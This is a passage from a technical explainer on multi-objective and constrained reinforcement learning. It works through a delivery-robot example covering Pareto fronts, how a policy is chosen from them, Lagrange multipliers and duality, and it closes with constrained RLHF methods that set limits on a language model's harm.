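Deep Sea Treasure has policies like C on its front, which explains why GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning do poorly there. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. Its front has no dents by design, and the two methods based on weighted sums do best. In Reacher, a robot arm tries to stay close to four balls at once. The difference between A2C and DQN on that problem is larger than most differences between methods, so the learning algorithm used inside the search matters at least as much as the search method.

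Nobody knows the true front for the harder problems. Röpke and colleagues estimated it by combining everything the methods found, so a policy that all of them missed would not count against any of them.

IPRO usually needs more experience than competing methods because it learns one policy at a time. Each experiment ran on a single processor core for at most three days, which is little compute by current standards, but the problems were small. The experiments also started from preset extreme values, whereas an engineer with a new problem would need extra training runs to find them.

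### Filling gaps in the front

C-MORL, Liu and colleagues' method, does not build the map of regions, which lets it handle more objectives. It first trains a few policies with different fixed weights. Then it finds the policies with the most empty space around them and extends the front from there, improving one objective at a time while limiting how much the others may fall. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objectives.

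Liu and colleagues prove that this search leads to Pareto-optimal policies if the limits are strict enough. They found that condition too restrictive in practice and used a looser rule, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

C-MORL had a higher average hypervolume than the other methods tested on all ten benchmarks. The paper's summary claims improvements of up to 35 per cent over the best existing methods, but in the published results the largest lead over the strongest competitor on any benchmark is 18 per cent. On two benchmarks the lead is 1 per cent or less, well within the variation between runs. C-MORL also ranked first on expected utility on nine of the ten benchmarks.

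The hardest benchmark was a building-heating task with nine objectives. Three methods, including PGMORL and GPI-LS, hadn't finished after 100 hours. C-MORL beat the best of the other methods that finished by 9 per cent on hypervolume, but by only about 1 per cent on expected utility. The number of objectives can explain the difference, because if a policy moves 1 per cent further from the reference point on each of nine objectives, the volume it covers grows by a factor of 1.01⁹, or about 9 per cent. Hypervolume can therefore make small improvements look large when there are many objectives.

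Training took between 500,000 and 2.5 million steps, depending on the benchmark. On a hopping-robot benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested how many policies to start with when the total was fixed at 1.5 million steps. Starting with 3 or 6 policies gave almost the same hypervolume, while starting with 11 gave about 5 per cent less than starting with 6, because each policy got less training. Doubling the total steps for 6 policies raised the hypervolume by 4 per cent. An engineer with limited computing power may do better with a few well-trained policies than with a dense front of poorly trained ones.

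### Mixing language models

A single training run of a large language model can cost far more than any of these experiments, so training dozens of versions is seldom practical. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, needs only one run for each reward. It trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, such as helpfulness or brevity, then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Changing the proportions in the average, from 50/50 to 80/20 for example, gives a different compromise without further training.

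This differs from alternating between B and D. When a robot switches between two policies, its average outcome always lies on the line between their outcomes. Averaging the parameters of two networks creates a third network, whose behaviour could be better or worse than that. The method works when copies of the same model have stayed similar enough during training for their averages to behave sensibly. An engineer has to test the mixtures to check this. Testing takes much less compute than training, so training two models and testing ten mixtures of them may take little more compute than the training alone.

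## Choosing one policy from the front

A front leaves out every policy that another policy dominates and shows the rest as outcomes, such as 17 deliveries on 3 kWh. It doesn't rank the remaining policies, because it contains no information about what the company wants. The robot's owner still has to pick one of A, B, C and D.

Hayes and colleagues describe two ways to pick a policy. Once the policies are ready, someone can write a scoring formula for a program to apply, or people can look at the outcomes and choose directly, leaving the formula implicit. Hayes and colleagues expect people to choose directly in most cases, because few can state such a formula.

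Hayes and colleagues also warn that the outcomes on a learned front are only estimates. If the estimate for the best policy is too low, users will pick a different one, which may disappoint them. Disappointment is more likely because the policy that looks best is often one whose estimate is too high. If ten policies are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one delivery, the policy that looks best will, on average, seem 1.5 deliveries better than it is. They therefore recommend running every policy again, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses.

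### The exchange rate behind a choice

Someone who picks an outcome also reveals something about their exchange rate. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a delivery earns the company 25 cents.

| Choice from A, B and D | Implied w, deliveries per kWh | Implied value of a kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 1.5 | below 37.5 cents |
| B | 1.5 to 4.5 | 37.5 cents to $1.13 |
| D | above 4.5 | above $1.13 |

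If electricity costs 30 cents per kWh, an owner who picks B gives up more money in deliveries than the company saves on electricity. The owner may have a good reason, such as wear on the battery, or may not have done the calculation, and a colleague can now ask which. No exchange rate makes C the best of the four policies, so an owner who chooses it probably has a limit in mind.

Choosing a policy from a denser front implies a more precise weight. On the smooth front described earlier, where deliveries are ten times the square root of the energy used, choosing a policy that uses E kWh implies w = 5/√E. An owner who chooses 4 kWh sets w to exactly 2.5, which is probably more precise than they had in mind.

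### Rules that choose automatically

Some rules pick a policy from the shape of the front alone. A common one picks the policy nearest to the ideal point, which combines the best value of each objective. For the robot, that point is 20 deliveries on 1 kWh, which no policy achieves. The table gives each policy's straight-line distance from the ideal point, with energy measured in three different units.

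| Policy | Energy in kWh | Energy in MJ | Energy in hundreds of Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 14.4 | 40.0 |
| B | **3.6** | **7.8** | 20.2 |
| C | 8.6 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| D | 12.0 | 12.0 | **12.0** |

The rule has the same problem as equal weights, since a change of units moves the choice from B to D. Dividing each objective by its range removes the units and selects B, but the choice then depends on the extreme policies. Adding the full-speed policy F to the set moves the ideal point to 22 deliveries and makes both ranges 14, so A becomes the nearest. The choice also depends on how distance is defined. Adding the two shortfalls, with energy in kWh, is equivalent to using a weighted sum with w = 1 and selects A even without F.

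Another rule looks for the knee of the front, the point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on the other. One definition draws a straight line between the two ends of the front and takes the policy furthest above it. B makes 17 deliveries at 3 kWh, where the line from D to A is at 14, and C makes 11.5 at 2 kWh, where the line is at 11, so B is the knee. Changing the units never changes this choice. But the line rises by 3 deliveries per kWh, so the policy furthest above it is the one with the highest reward at w = 3. The rule is therefore equivalent to equal-range normalisation, and adding F moves the choice to A, as before.

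If the knee is instead defined as the sharpest corner, the choice again depends on the units. On the outer edge of the front through D, B, A and F, the sharpest corner is A when energy is in kWh, where the line turns by 45 degrees at A and 21 degrees at B. In hundreds of watt-hours, the sharpest corner is B, where the line turns by 16 degrees, compared with 7 at A.

The Nash product, from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies together a policy's gains over a baseline on each objective. Recording energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours multiplies every product by 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the baseline, however, can change the ranking. The baselines in the table all have zero deliveries but different amounts of energy. A dash marks a policy that uses more energy than the baseline.

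| Baseline energy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kWh | – | 17 | 23 | **24** |
| 5 kWh | 0 | 34 | **34.5** | 32 |
| 6 kWh | 20 | **51** | 46 | 40 |
| 20 kWh | **300** | 289 | 207 | 152 |

Each of the four policies wins for some baseline. When two people bargain, the baseline is what each of them gets if the talks fail, which is at least partly a matter of fact. The obvious baseline here is having no robot, in which case the company would make no deliveries and use no electricity. Every policy uses more electricity than that, so this baseline doesn't select a policy. These rules can be used to choose a policy to start the discussion with, but each contains an exchange rate or a baseline that somebody should be able to defend.

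### How fronts grow with more objectives

With two objectives and four policies, an owner can simply read the list. More objectives make the list longer, because a policy needs to beat another on only one objective to avoid being dominated by it.

Random options show how fast this happens. Suppose there are n options whose scores on two objectives are independent. Sort them from best to worst on the first objective. The k-th option is undominated only if it has the best score on the second objective among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

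1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

the harmonic number, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 options. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives this result along with its extension to more objectives, from which the other figures follow.

| Objectives | Expected undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With enough objectives, hardly any option dominates another, so computing a Pareto front excludes almost nothing. One random option beats another on all d objectives with probability 1/2ᵈ. Since 1,000 options form 999,000 ordered pairs, the expected number of pairs in which the first option dominates the second at 20 objectives is 999,000/2²⁰, or just under one. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) proves the general result, with the threshold at a number of objectives about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number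 of options.

Real objectives aren't independent. More options remain on the front when objectives conflict, as deliveries and energy do, and fewer remain when they rise and fall together. Even so, *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to help people choose, puts the typical size of the front for five objectives in the hundreds, and says comparing trade-offs can be overwhelming with as few as three or four.

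### Shortening the list

The simplest way to shorten the list of policies on a front is to drop those that barely differ from others. In a version Roijers and colleagues describe, every policy on the front must be within a set tolerance of one that stays on the list. Whoever sets the tolerance is deciding which differences matter. If the robot's owner ignores differences of up to 3 deliveries and 1 kWh, B and D are enough. B can replace A because it makes only 3 fewer deliveries, and it can replace C because it uses only 1 kWh more. But an owner whose charging point supplies only 2 kWh can't use B, and is left with D, which makes 3.5 fewer deliveries than C.

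Another approach groups similar policies and shows the chooser one from each group. Grouping by outcomes alone can mislead, because policies with nearly the same averages may behave very differently. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two water policies with similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. The paper's method runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five situations where the choice of action matters most to later rewards. It then looks for groups of policies that are similar in both their outcomes and these situations. In four test environments, it got better clustering scores than a standard method, but those scores don't show whether it helps people choose better.

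*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a modified version of Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem described earlier. Treasures lie on both sides of the map, so neighbouring policies on the front may head in opposite directions. If one side were another country's waters, a naval commander would care a great deal about the difference, but the front shows only treasure and time.

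To address this, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and use a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar lists. The method then flags pairs of policies that are close together on the front but far apart in behaviour. People still have to judge whether a flagged difference matters, but the flag is useful because two robot policies could both make 17 deliveries on 3 kWh while only one drives along crowded pavements.

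How far a list can shrink also depends on what the analyst assumes about the chooser. In his dissertation, Röpke computed policies for randomly generated problems with two objectives, then removed those that no chooser of a given kind would want. In the largest problems, which had only 15 states, the averages were:

| Assumption about the chooser | Policies left |
|---|---|
| Avoids risk and cares about the result of each run | 639 |
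| The same, after also removing policies that a mixture of others beats | 53% of these |
| Cares only about averages | 3.4% |
| Cares only about a weighted sum of averages | 1.3% |

Assuming that only averages matter cuts the list from hundreds of policies to about twenty. But the shorter list may leave out the best policy for someone who judges each run separately. Röpke illustrates this with two imaginary decision-makers who want balanced results. One scores each run by the product of the objectives, and the other by whichever objective is lower.

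### Asking questions along the way

With two objectives, an analyst can find a person's preferred policy without showing them the whole list. The analyst orders the policies by energy use, asks which of two neighbours in the middle the person prefers, discards the half on the losing side and repeats. Ten questions are enough for about 1,000 policies. This works if the person's preference rises to a single peak along the front and then falls, but a dent in the front can prevent that. At w = 5.4, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.7, so an owner asked to compare them picks B. The analyst then discards C and D, although D scores 2.6. Asking only about A, B and D avoids this mistake for anyone whose preferences fit a weighted sum.

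Choosing a policy takes a more complex procedure when there are more objectives. Hayes and colleagues describe one by Zintgraf and others for a traffic problem with 11 objectives, including delays and queue lengths for different road users. People compare pairs of solutions, and a statistical model estimates how they would score the rest. The model also uses the fact that improving one objective without harming any other never makes a solution worse, so people need to make fewer comparisons.

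Asking users for their preferences during training, rather than afterwards, can also save computation. Zeng's (2025) master's thesis, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, adapts PGMORL, which keeps a population of policies. After each round, the user picks a favourite, and the algorithm looks only for policies that improve on it within certain bounds. Users who change their minds can return to an earlier policy outside those bounds. In *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2025) also let the decision-maker direct the search, and say that this is more efficient when there are more than about ten objectives.

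In Zeng's experiments, asking the user during the search led to a preferred policy faster when the user strongly favoured one objective. The search could also get stuck near an early choice that was good but not the best. A program with a fixed scoring formula simulated the user, which makes the runs easy to compare. But the experiments therefore can't test one of the main arguments for asking during the search, that people learn what they want as they see what is possible.

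### From a reservoir to a decision

Hayes and colleagues work through a small version of the reservoir problem. At each step, an agent decides how much water to release from a dam. Holding water back raises the risk of flooding upstream, but releasing it leaves less to meet later demand, which on average exceeds the inflow. The agent's two scores are penalties for flooding and for unmet demand.

One method rewards a set of policies for being undominated and spread out. In each of 30 rounds, it tried 50 policies and ran each ten times. Of the last 50 policies, 48 were reasonably close to the front and 11 were undominated, compared with about 4.5 expected among 50 random options with independent scores.

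For comparison, they drew 30 random pairs of weights and trained once for each pair, using a similar algorithm. Most of the resulting policies had similar scores, near −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for demand, so a committee would have had little choice among them. This approach also took 30 times as many simulated runs (450,000 instead of 15,000). The comparison is somewhat unfair to weighted sums, since choosing the weights the way optimistic linear support does would probably have given better results than drawing them at random.

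Hayes and colleagues show the policies in scatter plots of the two scores, but nobody chooses one. In a real case, they would leave the decision to a local council or government, which would need a different display because a flooding score of −2 means little to a councillor. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show whether there is a little water every spring or one disaster in 20 years. A councillor could more easily judge the number of homes flooded in a bad year and the area of crops lost.

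The Nile has the same conflict on a much larger scale. Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam could hold back water that Egypt and Sudan depend on. In the example in Osika and colleagues' survey, a policy sets the monthly releases from four reservoirs over 20 years, or 960 decisions in all. A simplified version has four objectives, and the survey shows its front in two ways. One chart gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across all four. It looks cluttered, and highlighting the best policy for each objective doesn't help much, because those extremes may suit nobody. The other uses a scatter plot for each pair of objectives. Four objectives need six plots and ten would need 45, and it is hard to follow one policy from plot to plot.

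The survey uses the Nile as an example for comparing displays and doesn't report a decision by the three governments. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) is likewise about finding the policies on the front, which is a different task from helping a health ministry choose one. Researchers have put far more work into computing fronts than into observing people use them.

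### Does postponing the choice help?

A sceptic could say that a front only moves the judgement. Somebody still has to decide how much flooding to risk for the sake of the farms, and that choice implies a weight. The engineers also keep much of their influence, because they decide which objectives to measure, which policies to drop from the list and how to draw the chart.

The usual reply is that people judge outcomes better than coefficients, and that the right people can be the ones to judge. For example, a council can debate whether to accept a flood every 20 years, which few councillors could do with a weight of 0.7. Afterwards, anyone can see from the record what they chose and what they turned down, and work out the exchange rate that their choice implies.

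Looking at outcomes can also reveal that the objectives are wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls a city's traffic lights, with pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the city makes pollution near schools a separate objective. The front would not reveal this problem because it would show only the city's total pollution.

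The evidence that outcomes are easier to judge is mostly indirect. The self-driving reward functions that scored a crash above staying parked show how badly people can misjudge coefficients. Presumably none of their designers would have picked that crash rate from a list. Research on how people form preferences, which Osika and colleagues cite, suggests that people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, and that the answer depends on the context. This is a reason to wait until the options are known. It also means the options shown can influence the choice, so adding F to the list might change an owner's mind about A and B, in addition to changing the answer a formula gives.

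The advantage probably shrinks as the list grows. The survey also cites a finding that people can consider only so many dimensions at once, and choosing among hundreds of policies with five objectives may be harder than answering four questions about exchange rates. A direct test would have one group set weights and another choose from a front, then compare how happy each group was with the resulting behaviour and whether they would make the same choice a month later.

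## Setting limits in place of weights

An owner who would pick policy C because of a limit on energy can set that limit before training instead of choosing a weight for energy. The agent then makes as many deliveries as it can without exceeding the limit.

Researchers model such tasks as constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task: the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a controller with several objectives that minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Written with returns, the problem is to

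maximise V₀ subject to V₁ ≥ c₁, …, Vₙ ≥ cₙ,

where V₀ is the objective to maximise and c₁ to cₙ are the limits on the rest. For something unwanted, such as energy use, the inequality points the other way.

Each limit is in the units of its own objective. Suppose the robot may use at most 2.5 kWh per hour. This limit is 9 in megajoules and 25 in hundreds of watt-hours. In all three units it rules out A and B and allows C and D, so the choice of units doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. Nobody has to normalise the objectives or decide how many deliveries a kWh is worth.

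If the algorithm uses discounted returns, the engineer has to enter the limit as a discounted total. When each step lasts an hour and γ is 0.99, steady use of 2.5 kWh per hour gives a limit of 2.5/(1 − 0.99) = 250 kWh. Early hours count for more in that total than later ones.

### The robot with 2.5 kWh per hour

Of the four policies, only C and D stay within 2.5 kWh, and C is better, with 11.5 deliveries. If the limit applies to the average and the robot may switch between policies, it can do better by following B 75 per cent of the time and D the other 25 per cent:

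energy: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 kWh

deliveries: 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 8 = 14.75.

To show that no other mixture does better, give the energy limit a price of λ deliveries per kWh. The robot pays this price for every kWh above the limit and receives it for every kWh below:

score = deliveries − λ × (energy − 2.5).

This formula is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. A policy that stays within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score is at least as high as its deliveries. The highest score at any given λ is therefore an upper bound on the deliveries the robot can make without breaking the rule.

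| λ | Best policy | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 |
| 1.5 | A and B tie | 16.25 |
| 3 | B | 15.5 |
| 4.5 | B and D tie | **14.75** |
| 6 | D | 17 |

The lowest of these upper limits is 14.75, where B and D tie:

17 − 0.5λ = 8 + 1.5λ, so λ = 4.5.

The mixture of B and D makes exactly 14.75 deliveries, so it must be the best.

The engineer stated a limit, and the calculation turned it into a weight of 4.5 deliveries per kWh. But that weight alone doesn't determine the mixture. At λ = 4.5, B, D and every mixture of the two score 14.75, including mixtures that break the limit. A limit of 1.5 kWh has the same multiplier but would let the robot follow B only a quarter of the time. An engineer who trained an ordinary agent with w = 4.5 might get either B or D.

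*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the multipliers are even less informative. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region between them. Choosing between its two moves with equal probability solves the problem. But if either of the outer regions has a weight above 1, the agent stays forever in the one with the larger weight. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time in the middle region, more than the third that the limits allow. The correct weights are both exactly 1, and with those weights every policy earns the same reward.

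### When limits and weights are equivalent

For the robot, the lowest upper limit equalled the best achievable result, which mathematicians call a zero duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The robot's rewards are bounded, and it satisfies Slater's condition because D uses 1.5 kWh less than the limit.

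The proof relies on mixing policies. If one policy is best under a strict limit and another under a loose one, some policy achieves the average of their results and meets the average of the two limits. A graph of the best result against the limit is therefore concave, which is enough to make the gap zero. The argument fails if the robot has to follow one of its four policies all the time. The best result is then 11.5 deliveries, and the gap is 3.25.

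Paternain and colleagues extend the result to policies represented by a neural network, with a gap that shrinks as the network can approximate any policy more closely. They also conclude that varying the limits traces the same Pareto front as varying the weights, so an engineer can choose whichever is easier to state. They think limits are usually easier.

The result assumes that the engineer trains for a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must meet their limits in the worst of several possible environments, and gives an example where the gap is above zero. The gap disappears when there is only one possible environment.

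### A price that rises when the agent breaks the limit

In practice nobody knows the multiplier in advance, because it depends on policies the agent hasn't learned yet. Most algorithms adjust it during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (energy − limit)),

where η is a step size. If the agent uses too much energy, the price rises, and if it uses less than the limit, the price falls. Here is the loop for the robot, with η = 0.4 and a starting price of zero, assuming that each round of training finds the best policy for the current price.

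| Round | λ | Policy | Energy, kWh | Change in λ each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 to 1 | A | 5 | +1 |
| 3–15 | 2 to 4.4 | B | 3 | +0.2 |
| 16 | 4.6 | D | 1 | −0.6 |
| 17–19 | 4 to 4.4 | B | 3 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 4.6 | D | 1 | −0.6 |

From round 17 on, three rounds of B and one of D repeat indefinitely, which is the correct mixture. Over 1,000 rounds the robot averages 2.51 kWh, but no single round uses the right amount of energy. An engineer who stops and keeps the latest policy gets either B, which breaks the limit, or D, which makes 6.75 fewer deliveries than the mixture. The robot also breaks the limit in each of the first 15 rounds.

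One remedy is averaging, in which the engineer saves the policies from many rounds and the robot picks one at random each time it starts work. This is easy with two policies but impractical with thousands of large networks.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the current Lagrange multiplier part of what the agent observes, and train it to act well whatever the multiplier's value. The multiplier keeps changing while the agent runs, so the robot switches between B and D by itself. In one test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four respective regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each.

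The four researchers who proposed that method also wrote the 2019 paper on the duality gap, which concluded that algorithms with a moving multiplier converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. By 2021 they held that such algorithms do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. The zero-gap result still holds, so the right multiplier gives the right score, but it is difficult to get a policy from that multiplier.

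Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, blames the relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates. Nearly all the papers he knew of changed the multiplier slowly, so that the policy could settle between changes. But a policy that settles goes to an extreme, as the robot does in the table. In a small simulation with two actions, this made the policy swing back and forth without end. When he reversed the speeds, the policy approached the correct mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. He hadn't seen a complete proof that this works in general.

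Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use ideas from control engineering. The standard update adds up all past violations, so the price can still be rising when the violation has almost ended, and it stays high for some time afterwards. A thermostat that worked this way would overheat the room and then let it get too cold. Many industrial controllers combine three terms, which gives

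λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest increase in cost).

The proportional term, with strength K_P, changes the penalty as soon as the limit is exceeded, and its effect ends as soon as the violation does. The integral term, with strength K_I, is the standard update. The derivative term, with strength K_D, raises the penalty while the constrained quantity is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

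Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The standard update overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term could also prevent overshoot. A much larger integral gain, K_I, also stopped the oscillation on its own, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

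Scale still matters during training. Multiplying the main reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times as large, so the algorithm takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's effect on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost the same way when rewards were a tenth or ten times their normal size.

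### Limits and the reward hypothesis

Constraints also bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward can express every goal. Szepesvári shows that combining all the rewards into one, even with the right multipliers, does not always make the limits unnecessary, because a problem with limits may require a random policy for the best result. A problem with a single reward always has a best policy without randomness.

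In his example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right. Staying earns nothing, and moving earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least zero. If the agent starts on the left 80 per cent of the time, the best policy moves right from there with a probability of 25 per cent. It averages 0.4 on the main reward, twice as much as always staying, while always moving breaks the limit.

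Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems that start with such limits. He still recommends research on single rewards, because the same algorithms can train the policy while an additional loop adjusts the multipliers. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a compatible result for a broader class of problems that includes those with limits. It shows that no fixed reward can express these goals. In the robot example, the reward changes whenever the loop adjusts the multiplier.

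How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether a limit on an average is a reasonable goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the exact conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, which seems more useful than a yes or no. A defender could say that the company cares only about what happens when the robot exceeds 2.5 kWh, such as a fine or a blown fuse. The engineer could then include penalties for those consequences in the reward. Most engineers would find the limit easier to state than the penalties when it comes from a law or the fixed capacity of a charging point.

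### Tracing the front by moving the limit

Limits can also produce a whole front. In the epsilon-constraint method, an engineer maximises one objective under a limit on the other, tightens the limit to just below the result and repeats. If the robot has to follow one policy all the time, it goes like this:

| Energy limit | Best policy |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| Just below 5 kWh | B |
| Just below 3 kWh | C |
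| Just below 2 kWh | D |
| Just below 1 kWh | None possible |

The method finds C, which no weighted sum can find, but it needs a way to solve each constrained problem over single policies. Adjusting a Lagrange multiplier in a loop doesn't work, because the loop alternates between B and D. The number of runs also grows with the number of objectives, as quickly as it does when guessing weights. C-MORL needs fewer runs because it applies limits only around gaps in the front.

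### Strict priorities

Lexicographic ordering avoids both weights and limits by ranking the objectives. The agent first does as well as possible on the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. If deliveries come first, the robot follows A, or the full-speed policy F if it is available. A policy that made 22.001 deliveries on 100 kWh would rank above even F.

This problem is worse for real agents, which only estimate their returns. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the second objective would almost never affect the choice.

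The usual solution is slack, which lets the agent give up a stated amount of the first objective. With a slack of 3 deliveries, the robot considers every policy that makes at least 17 and picks B, which uses the least energy of those. With energy first and a slack of 1 kWh, it considers policies that use at most 2 kWh and picks C. Slack turns the priority into a limit relative to the best achievable result, so some policy can always meet it. However, the limit can shift because of a policy nobody would choose. If F is available, a slack of 3 requires at least 19 deliveries, and the robot switches from B to A. With a fixed minimum of 17 deliveries, it would still pick B.

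### Limits in language models

Companies want a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful, but the two aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Training on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) normally rewards the chatbot with a single score learned from people's choices between answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and used their judgements to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The language model was then trained to maximise average helpfulness while keeping its average harm score below a limit, which was enforced by a multiplier adjusted during training. There were three rounds of this process, and from the second on, testers tried to provoke harmful answers to collect more difficult prompts.

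Another early use of limits was to counter over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and its score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts. The researchers first train a model to maximise the score alone and compare its progress with a more reliable judge, to find the score at which quality stops improving. They then train a new model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model. Once the new model gets there, the multiplier falls and the pressure for a higher score eases, whereas a fixed weight would maintain that pressure. However, finding the target requires the more reliable judge, and a company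 that could afford to use that judge throughout training wouldn't need the target.

*Safe RLHF* is still the standard starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses the same objective to test a new algorithm, but caps the multiplier so that it can't grow without bound. If the cap is too low, the limit becomes an ordinary weight. With a cap of 3, the robot would follow B and use 3 kWh indefinitely.

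*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the approach to models that also process images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier,

new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average harm score),

where α is a step size and the limit is zero. The logarithm keeps λ positive. Because λ also appears on the right, a small multiplier reacts slowly. If α is 0.1 and the harm score averages 0.5, one update raises a multiplier of 4 by 22 per cent but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.5 per cent. A model that has been safe for a long time may therefore get away with harmful answers for many updates before the price responds.

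The most detailed numbers come from *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). It started with a model trained at a fixed multiplier of 2, then let the multiplier adjust for 20 training steps with batches of 16, which took less than an hour. The multiplier rose when the model's harm score was above the limit and fell when it was below. Looser limits made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well, so they were still using trial and error, but to set a limit instead of a weight. A learned harm score has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell whether 1.495 is strict or lax.

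Much of the later work changes the kind of guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal assurance of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. If training stops as soon as the average on a test sample falls just below the limit, the chance that the true average is also below it may be little more than 50%. The paper's own method, HC-RLHF, requires that chance to be high. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 method called RAD goes further and constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. That paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm as the model writes its answer.

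Two other papers address the changing penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for a method whose final model approaches the solution, which would remove the need to average models from earlier rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. For the robot, a penalty of more than 11 deliveries for each kWh above 2.5 in any hour would make C the best policy, because B would lose at least 5.5 of its 17 deliveries. Mixing B with D wouldn't help, since D's lower energy use in some hours wouldn't offset B's excess in others. A fixed penalty can therefore make C the best policy, which no weight can do, but the engineer has to choose the size of the penalty.

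### What limits get wrong

An engineer may set a limit that no policy can meet, such as 0.8 kWh for the robot. The penalty on energy then never stops rising, and deliveries count for less and less. With one limit, the engineer can easily check for this beforehand by training on energy alone. Several limits may each be possible separately but not together. For example, the robot can stay within 2 kWh, and it can make 13 deliveries an hour, but the best mixture of policies at 2 kWh makes only 12.5. Szepesvári cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that checking whether any policy without randomness meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Engineers may still want such policies, because it is hard to defend a car or a website whose behaviour depends on chance.

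A limit also gives no credit for doing better than it requires. Under a limit of 3 kWh, a policy that makes 17.1 deliveries on 3 kWh beats one that makes 17 on 1 kWh, although hardly any owner would prefer it. This matters most for harm, where a designer may want as little as possible and use the limit only as a minimum standard. The remedy is to keep a weight on energy in the objective and add the limit. With a weight of 1.2 and a limit of 2.5 kWh, the multiplier falls to 3.3, since B and D still tie when the weight and multiplier add up to 4.5.

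An average can hide rare but severe failures. A robot that uses 2 kWh in 99 hours out of 100 and 52 kWh in the other averages 2.5 kWh per hour. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines safety for each answer separately, so the answer with a score of 50 would count as unsafe whatever the others scored.

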